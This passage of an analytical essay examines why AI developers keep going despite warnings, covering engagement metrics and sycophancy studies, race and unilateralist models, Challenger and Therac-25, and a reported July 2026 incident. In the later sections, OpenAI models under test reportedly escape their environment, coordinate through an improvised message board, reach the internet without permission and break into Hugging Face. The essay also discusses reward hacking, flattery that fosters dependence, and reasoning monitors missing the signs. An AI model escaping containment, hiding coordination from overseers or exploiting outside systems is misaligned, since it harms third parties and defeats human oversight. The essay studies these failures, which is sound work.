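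People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, by 7.4 points on a 100-point scale, but no more helpful. Much of the extra appeal wore off within the month, while attachment grew. Their users were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, yet four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. So a product can make people want to return without being more useful to them.

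A company could try to separate the two by asking users how helpful each reply was. This works for friendliness but may fail for flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more candid model. Those who got the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

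Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, after a single conversation. The HH test recorded what ChatGPT's users actually did, and they came back more often. It can't show how much of that was due to flattery, since HH also differed from the older version in other ways. The evidence suggests that a rise in daily return may reflect better answers, more flattery or some of each, and that a company can't tell which from the figure alone. The company would learn more by asking people a month later whether the advice had worked out, but this would make every update slower.

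Time spent with a chatbot may also replace time with other people. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. On that view, it counts as a success when someone spends an evening with the chatbot instead of a friend.

### What investors and running costs add

OpenAI used to judge its demonstrations by whether they impressed people, and usage did not matter much. When Turley arranged to track usage in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered. The company later hired thousands of people, many from technology giants that try to keep users on their screens.

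OpenAI now describes its growth as a flywheel. In its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, computing power leads to better models, which attract more users, who bring in revenue. A company with profits from another business can absorb a quarter without growth, but a startup that spends more than it earns has to keep persuading investors to cover the difference. How much they will pay depends largely on the growth they expect.

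OpenAI's finances in late 2026 show how large that difference can be. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The company expected to burn through $45 billion in cash that year, was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, and planned to list on the stock market in 2027. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. Its computing commitments to the end of the decade come to about $750 billion, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026).

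OpenAI replied that it was still very early in realising the technology's economic potential and that its advertising business was growing fast. It also had about $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it was in no danger of running out of money that winter.

Managers feel this pressure through targets. A team trying to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year will be reluctant to approve a safer version that loses 1% of them. OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Techmeme's *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users*. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and wanted side projects such as the video generator Sora to pause for eight weeks, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's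 direction and fend off Google*.

Advertising may strengthen the incentive to keep users chatting, because users who see advertisements bring in more money the longer they stay. A user who pays a flat monthly fee costs the company more the longer they chat, which gives it at least one reason not to encourage endless conversation.

None of these reports connects an investor to the decision to launch HH, and the finances of late 2026 can't explain a choice made in April 2025. The claim that investor pressure contributed rests on the general situation that employees described to the Times. OpenAI has also made decisions that went against growth. It withdrew HH even though the model had made users more likely to return each day, and it retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from people who loved it. Retiring GPT-4o put fairly little growth at risk, however, because only 0.1% of ChatGPT's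 users were still choosing it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

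## How many well-meaning developers add up to more risk

OpenAI could withdraw HH within days because it alone controlled the model. When twenty developers can build similar systems, no single developer can keep such a system from being released. Risk can then rise with the number of developers, even if each new one is as careful as the last. One reason is that more teams mean more chances that somebody misjudges a danger. The other is that rivalry can push every team to spend less on safety than it would like. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute built a simple model of each effect.

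### One mistaken team is enough

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, imagine several people who can each take an action that would affect all the others. Everyone wants the common good and acts on their own judgement. The action then happens more often than it should, because only one person needs to overestimate its value.

A model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, is a good example. Suppose *N* teams have each built such a model, releasing it would be a mistake, and each team has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance of at least one release is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 5%, that is 23% for five teams, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100. The risk grows with the number of teams even though no team becomes more careless.

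*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the unilateralist's curse to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much. Similarly, the team that releases a model is probably the one that most underestimated the danger. A team that knows others have held back should therefore doubt its own judgement. But teams often don't know, because a team that shelves a model has no reason to announce it.

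Real teams' judgements are linked because they read the same papers, hire from each other and run many of the same evaluations. If all 20 teams share a single judgement half the time and judge separately otherwise, the chance of a release falls from 64% to about 35%. If they always share one judgement, it falls to 5%. But all 20 teams make a shared mistake together, so the average number of mistaken teams is still one. Shared judgement therefore reduces harm on average when the first release does most of the damage, as with weights that anyone can copy, but not when each further release adds as much harm as the first.

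Giving every team a veto would stop a single team from making a mistaken release, but it could also block good releases. If each of 20 teams has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a good release dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will block it. A majority vote would do far better if the teams made their mistakes independently, since the chance of more than half of them being wrong would be below one in a billion. But if all the teams share one judgement, the vote will be wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single team.

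Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. People might instead discuss the decision first, give their own judgement less weight, or defer to the group. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes a more favourable view of people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. A researcher who publishes a flaw that a software company would rather hide is also a unilateralist. The objection seems strongest for actions that people can undo. A group that wrongly blocks a release can change its mind next year, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

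### A race between two teams

The unilateralist's curse involves mistakes without rivalry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model rivalry without mistakes. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each knows exactly what risk it is running. The model has few parts:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
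- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- Disaster then strikes with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

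Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ and win, which is worth about *s* − Δ. Cutting pays whenever *es* is greater than Δ. So the leader can't raise its safety above Δ/*e* without losing the race, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*. (If the lead is at least as large as *e*, the leader can afford complete safety.)

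With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The outcome is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. Both do much worse than if they had chosen complete safety, when the leader would have got 1 and the follower 0.5. Promising each other complete safety wouldn't solve the problem, because once the leader had committed to it, the follower could drop to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8 instead of the 0.5 it would have got by keeping its promise.

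### More teams and more knowledge

*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, adding teams narrows the lead. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), where *μ* is the full range of capability, so the gap is a third of that range with two teams and a tenth with nine.

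The number of teams also matters when they know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. Each of *n* teams with enmity *e* then chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams are completely safe, four face a 50% risk of disaster and ten face an 80% risk. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning has less to lose by cutting safety, because its safety level matters only if it wins.

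The stranger result concerns information. Here is the chance of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have, with *μ* at 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability only | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know how close the race is can't tell whether cutting corners would win it. More knowledge generally brings more danger, as Armstrong and colleagues conclude, but not always. At the lower enmity, two teams that know both teams' capabilities are safer than two that each know only their own, since a team that sees it is far behind has no reason to cut corners.

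In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities lowers the risk when rivals turn out to be far apart and raises it when they turn out to be close. They also found that races are usually safer when a small lead only slightly improves the chance of winning.

That second finding bears on the original model's most important assumption, that one team wins everything. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to many of the same customers, and so far neither has won. The model also treats safety only as a delay, though an unsafe product can drive customers away. Its teams choose just once, with no regulator and no way to sign an agreement. Han, Pereira and colleagues dropped the single choice in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), where developers compete over many rounds and copy whoever is doing well. They found that private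 and common interests conflicted only for some combinations of risk and timing, and so warned that regulating every case might not have the intended effect.

The model also omits developers who join a race to make it safer. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes this aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His company tries to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those firms then take much more interest in that practice. The model can't capture this effect because a newcomer can only add to the number of developers. But Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

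Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic's racing makes others race and the safety standard it races towards is "woefully inadequate". The disagreement is about whether the safety benefit outweighs the harm from added racing, and nobody has measured either one. Joining the race is much easier to justify for someone who already believes the technology is inevitable.

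### OpenAI's "code red"

In the race model, a developer whose lead disappears will give up some safety for speed. OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 looks like a natural test of this prediction. Schmitter (2025) reports in *OpenAI Declared Code Red. That's Everybody's Problem* that Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI on major benchmarks, and that Gemini was gaining users while ChatGPT lost them. Altman told staff in a memo to drop everything and fix ChatGPT, and OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, before Christmas. Companies can see from benchmarks and user counts how close their rivals are, which is dangerous in a close race.

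The episode confirms only half of the prediction, that a rival would make OpenAI speed up. Schmitter argues that OpenAI put speed before safety, but her article is an opinion column and doesn't identify a safety test that the company shortened or skipped. The priorities she lists also include reliability, and a more reliable product can be safer.

A change to OpenAI's rules fits the model better. In April 2025 the company said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment. Even with those conditions, the policy adopts the follower's reasoning. By autumn 2026 Altman was saying that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's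 chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

### The calls for a shared limit

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested in 2023 that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The idea became urgent after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs of one kind on hold for longer. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

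Within a month both companies' leaders wanted everyone to slow down. Altman raised the possibility of a joint pause with rival labs at a staff meeting, as Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
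2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He noted that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a measure for such limits: perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own figures but proposed no threshold or starting date. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't check them, as 凤凰网科技 points out in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026). On 30 November Amodei published principles for a law. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a movable cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but didn't explain who would enforce it.

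The race model predicts much of this. Both teams in the worked example would gain from a binding agreement, but neither can safely act as if one existed. Amodei writes that coordination would allow more time for safety work without a loss of commercial advantage. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, according to 凤凰网科技.

Anthropic's own waiting period gives the clearest sign of what rivalry costs. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes. A company that goes a short way alone and would go four to six times as far if its rivals had to follow is behaving much as the model says it should. (The shorter wait may also just be a trial.)

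The pauses fit this explanation less well. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and no rival had agreed to share that burden. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The explanation is hard to refute because it can accommodate even these pauses, if the companies had learned that the danger was greater than they thought or felt far enough ahead to accept a delay.

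### Whether the limits serve the people proposing them

The rival interpretation is that slowing down benefits whichever company is already ahead. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to its own advantage. Siddiqui points out that when Altman raised a pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and a company in that position loses less by slowing down. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay, though one morning's share price is weak evidence of why he wrote it. Some of the companies' employees told Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, that they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

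Some evidence suggests that these companies aren't mainly seeking protection. Pachocki accepted that publishing the perplexity figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Amodei wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with a federal law. A firm that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite.

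Self-interest doesn't count against the race model, though, because every team in it acts in its own interest. It matters more whom a limit would hold back. A cap on capability stops the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up, whereas an expensive audit is hardest on a small company. OpenAI's proposals are for a cap, which counts in their favour, but the cap has no set level and nobody to check compliance, so it doesn't hold anyone back yet. The follower in the two-team race would sign it and still drop its safety to just under 0.8.

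## Warnings that did not stop the work

Unlike the teams in the race model, who know exactly how much risk they are running, real developers learn about a risk in pieces, perhaps from a damaged part or an alert in the middle of the night. Each time, somebody has to decide whether to stop, and often they carry on. The best explanations of why come from accidents that had nothing to do with AI, and they imply quite different remedies.

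### Challenger and the widening limit

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint between two segments of a booster rocket. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup, that were supposed to hold the gas in. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching in such cold weather.

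The obvious explanation is that NASA's managers knew the launch was dangerous and broke the rules to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find something like that. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, and that engineers and managers had gradually come to see damaged seals as normal. This is what she called the normalization of deviance, where deviance means any departure from how the design was supposed to perform. It happened in four steps:

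1. An anomaly appeared. The design assumed that hot gas would never touch the O-rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one.
2. Engineers explained it. They blamed small holes in the putty that shielded the seal.
3. Managers accepted it within a wider limit. When the erosion came back in early 1984, engineers calculated that it could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a seal with 0.095 inches missing still held, so NASA decided that some erosion was no reason to stop flying.
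4. The wider limit became the new baseline. Reviewers stopped asking why gas was reaching the seals at all and asked whether the latest damage was worse than what they had already accepted.

In April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a primary seal in a space shuttle booster, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and also damaged the backup. Engineers explained this too, saying that a leak test had missed a faulty seal. NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's last.

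Nobody in this history decided to fly a shuttle they thought unsafe. Each decision was a small step from the one before, and each safe landing seemed to confirm it, though safe landings were weak evidence. The shuttle had made 24 safe launches in a row, and there would have been a 29% chance of that even if every launch had carried a 5% chance of disaster.

On the eve of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching with the seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience. They couldn't prove that colder seals were unsafe. The coldest launch had let the most soot past a seal, but soot had also got past one at 75°F. NASA's managers were not convinced, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The engineers felt they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe.

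Better evidence was available. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted the flights without damage too, which the engineers' charts had left out. All four flights with seals at 63°F or below had heat damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300. (The commission knew what it was looking for, so this figure makes the pattern seem a little more obvious than it was.)

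On Vaughan's account, telling managers to be more honest or careful would have changed little, because they already thought they were both. It would help more to write down the original limit, stop when something exceeds it, and have someone outside the group decide whether to widen it. Anyone who wants to continue should also have to show that continuing is safe.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, called some accidents "normal", meaning that they are built into the system, even if they are rare. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Some systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't see. Some are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly sets off another and leaves no time to step in. Perrow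 argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, however careful everybody is.

The managers Vaughan studied learned to discount a meaningful warning, whereas the operators Perrow described face a jumble of signals that make sense only afterwards, so telling them to pay more attention doesn't help. Extra safety devices may not help much either, since each one adds new interactions. Managers should instead simplify the system or build in slack, so that a failure in one part doesn't spread. If they can't, and the worst outcome is catastrophic, Perrow thought they should give the system up. He would have abandoned nuclear power but kept chemical plants and aircraft.

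Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, because one known part failed and people had warned about it. He also thought Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. The argument on the eve of the launch gives that view some support. A senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The engineers hadn't normalized the danger that night, but their bosses overruled them.

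### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, so it was vital that this beam never reached a patient without the target in place. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate hardware prevented this. AECL, the manufacturer, reused parts of the older software in the Therac-25 but left out much of the protective hardware, relying on the software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis barely covered software errors. In it, the company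 put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, with no apparent basis.

The older software's safety record was misleading. After two accidents in Texas, a physicist in Chicago found that the Therac-20 contained the same programming fault. When students there typed in treatments in unusual ways, the machine's fuses blew and nobody was hurt. AECL had come to trust the software because of years of safe use that had actually depended on the hardware.

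AECL then explained away one injury after another:

| Accident | What AECL made of it |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Its engineers told the hospital's physicist that the overdose he suspected was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | It couldn't reproduce the fault, blamed a switch, and claimed that its repair made the machine at least 100,000 times safer |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | It wrote that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury |
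| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Its engineers found nothing wrong and suggested an electric shock |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | It accepted the fault after the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | The cause turned out to be a different software fault |

In Tyler the fault appeared only when an operator corrected a setting within about eight seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets. An engineer testing the machine slowly would never see it, while a practised operator was more likely to trigger it. The last accident had a different rare trigger. A software counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped a safety check.

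The operators are a better example of normalization in Vaughan's sense than AECL, which never accepted that there had been any overdoses. The machine often stopped with messages such as "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't usefully explain, and the operators could resume by pressing a single key. A radiation therapist at one clinic reported around 40 faults on some days, which people there took to mean that patients were getting too little radiation. In Tyler, when the machine stopped with "Malfunction 54", the operator pressed the key, which had worked on every previous day, and gave the patient a second overdose.

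Perrow's theory explains why the faults were so hard to find, but not why the machine stayed in use. Each treatment is separate, so any hospital could have stopped after an injury, and Tyler did stop for a while. Tyler resumed treatments because AECL said the machine couldn't have caused the overdose and that the company knew of no similar accidents, even though Hamilton had reported one the previous summer. The second Tyler patient received his overdose four days after the machine went back into service.

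### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as her main example in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The political theorist Dennis Thompson had described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to blame any of them. Nissenbaum argued that computing has the same problem, because teams write the software, their companies combine it with other people's software and sell it, and the staff of other organisations run it.

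She reasoned that to blame someone for a harm, we usually need to show that they helped cause it and were at fault, for instance by being reckless or negligent. In a large organisation, people can help cause a harm without being at fault. The programmer whose mistake triggered the Tyler overdoses might never have heard that the new machine would lack the old hardware, and whoever decided to remove the hardware might never have heard of the mistake. Each could then truthfully point to the other's part in the overdoses.

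Nissenbaum listed other barriers to accountability in computing. People treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer as if it had made the decision, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. She thought these barriers let people escape blame after a failure and also meant that fewer people looked for failures in advance, because people have less reason to look when they don't expect to answer for what goes wrong.

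An organisation can miss a danger even when its employees are honest and fairly diligent. Suppose the danger would be obvious to anyone who had three particular facts, but a different employee holds each of them. If each fact has a 70% chance of reaching the person who decides, all three arrive only 34% of the time. The remedy is for managers to name one person who can stop the work and make sure that everything odd reaches that person.

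### OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing how good the models were at hacking so that it could choose safeguards for them. The staff who ran the tests plainly didn't want a real attack, but people at the company had several chances to stop the work or watch it more closely.

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees had emailed top executives months before, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible to release the models on time. In the longer version of the article carried by Business Standard, the employees said that no extra security measures followed. Reporters saw the messages,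 but the article doesn't give their exact dates or show how specific they were.

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw a model using an improvised message board, which let models communicate when they were supposed to work alone. The team also saw cases of internet access that the test's rules didn't allow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these findings but doesn't explain what the team did with the information.

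On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the message board for themselves. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* names this decision and the May sighting as the main warnings OpenAI missed.

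The test went on for another week, until the models' activity knocked out an internal service late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that the models had taken control of the service. The responders took it offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of this response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, according to OpenAI, although responders had identified it on 27 June.

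The break-in at Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI had gone a week without knowing.

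### OpenAI's explanation

One of the two main reasons OpenAI gives for missing the signals is that it wasn't running its best monitors on these tests. It already had systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, and used them on many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident.

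The other reason is that the warnings didn't reach the right people. OpenAI's technical report notes that this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer asks whether an outsider has got in, and in June the answer was no. A researcher who sees a model cheating on a test thinks of a training problem. Both would be right by the standards of their own job, and neither would necessarily think to call the other. (OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a test.)

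OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and they differ slightly in how much they blame the company. The summary says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says they "could have". Only "should have" admits a fault, because an engineer can accept "could have" about almost any accident.

Outsiders can't check most of this. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behaviour, but Forlini reports that it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Their 91 pages therefore cover what the models did after the tests resumed. The public knows about the decisions in May and June, and the choice to resume, only from OpenAI's own account and what employees have told reporters.

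### Which explanation fits best

Perrow's theory has some support here, because the models combined several previously unknown weaknesses and, once they were out, moved faster than the staff. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing. When three companies with different managers report the same kind of failure, the cause may be the work itself rather than how any one company is managed.

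But this was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because hacking tests are not tightly coupled in the way a reactor is. Nobody depends on them hour by hour, and OpenAI showed on 5 July that it could interrupt the models' access when it wanted to. About six weeks passed between the sighting in May and the break-in, and staff could have prevented the accident on any working day in that time by stopping a test.

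When David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned that autumn, he made an argument similar to Perrow's. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. But Perrow blamed the structure of certain technologies, while trial and error is a method that OpenAI chose. NASA used a similar method with the O-rings, finding a problem, fixing or explaining it, and flying again.

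Normalization of deviance fits the advice of 27 June fairly well. Models often get good scores in ways their makers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes this as a common problem in all leading models and says it has patched the great majority of the cases it has seen. An engineer who has watched models cheat many times may well see this as one more case and let the test run. The restart on 7 July also resembles the third step in Vaughan's sequence, because responders found an explanation and repaired what they had explained.

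Vaughan could trace a limit's rise from zero to 0.090 inches through years of launch reviews. The public record of OpenAI's tests covers a few weeks and doesn't show whether staff had widened a written limit, or what the on-call engineers had let pass before. Normalization is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it yet.

The problem of many hands explains more of the known facts than either. The team in May knew that a model had reached the internet, the responders in June knew that the message board was part of a hacking test, and the leaders in July knew how much damage the models could do to an internal system. If one person had known all three facts, the tests would surely have stayed closed for longer than two days, but no one seems to have known them all. This explanation also doesn't require anyone to have been callous or stupid, which fits what we know of the staff.

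It doesn't excuse the executives, though. The employees emailed people with the authority to add monitoring, and as far as we know those people put the schedule first. Perrow's complaint about Vaughan, that the warning arrived and somebody with power turned it down, also applies to the problem of many hands. OpenAI later named the missing monitoring as a reason for the failure, and working monitors might have connected the other warnings without anybody having to pass them on.

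One outside expert told Scientific American that letting a model get that far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness depends partly on which risks a person knew about. The emails suggest that executives knew of a concern about monitoring, but they don't show that anyone had told them a model might break into another company. On the public evidence, negligence is easier to argue than recklessness.

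### How many warnings came to nothing

All of these warnings seem more convincing now than they did at the time. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, wrote in July 1985 that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Five more shuttle flights were completed safely before the Challenger disaster, and anyone judging Boisjoly by results at the end of 1985 would have called him an alarmist.

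OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent numbers, such as how many similar alerts its security tools raised that spring, or how often on-call staff let a test continue and nothing happened. No one knows how many other employees wrote to executives about dangers that never appeared. The New York Times included the two emails because they turned out to be right. The same kind of information is missing for the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off.

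Under Learned Hand's rule for weighing precautions, the missing numbers matter less when responding costs little. Suppose, with invented figures, that pausing one test for a day costs $100,000 and that a break-in costs everyone affected $20 million. If a pause would prevent the break-in, pausing is worth the money when more than one alert in 200 is real. With these figures, the on-call staff should have stopped the test even if 190 out of 200 such alerts had been false alarms.

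The same calculation can favour the executives. If meeting the employees' concerns had delayed a release by a month, at a cost of $200 million, even the certainty of a $20 million break-in wouldn't have justified the delay. A company will be tempted to leave out losses that fall on others, as much of this one fell on Hugging Face, but it could count the full $20 million and still refuse to wait. The calculation changes if a failure could be far worse than one break-in. OpenAI itself now thinks it could be, calling the incident a "warning shot".

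The employees' reported complaint was about monitoring, and OpenAI already had monitors. Extending them to the hacking tests would have taken some computing power and engineers' time, but it's hard to believe this would have delayed a release by a month. The warnings also differed in how much evidence they offered. An email about poor monitoring could describe almost any fast-growing company, and most such emails probably aren't followed by any harm. But when a model reaches the internet during a test designed to keep it offline, the barrier has already failed. Staff could have seen that in May by comparing what the model was doing with what the test allowed, without having to predict a break-in at Hugging Face.

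## Codes, training and ethics review

Some developers never think to look for a danger, and others see one and talk themselves out of acting. To improve their judgement, professional bodies write codes of ethics, companies run training, and universities and conferences review research. Most studies of these efforts record what people say they would do, because that is much easier to collect than what they did.

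### Reading the code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the code affects decisions. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and received a short version with a link to the full text.

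Everyone then read 11 scenarios, many adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. For each one they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, for students or professionals. Excluding the students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an emissions test. By the study's counts, 43% of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics said they would write test-evading software, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. That gap could easily be due to chance, and it provides no evidence that seeing the code discouraged them.

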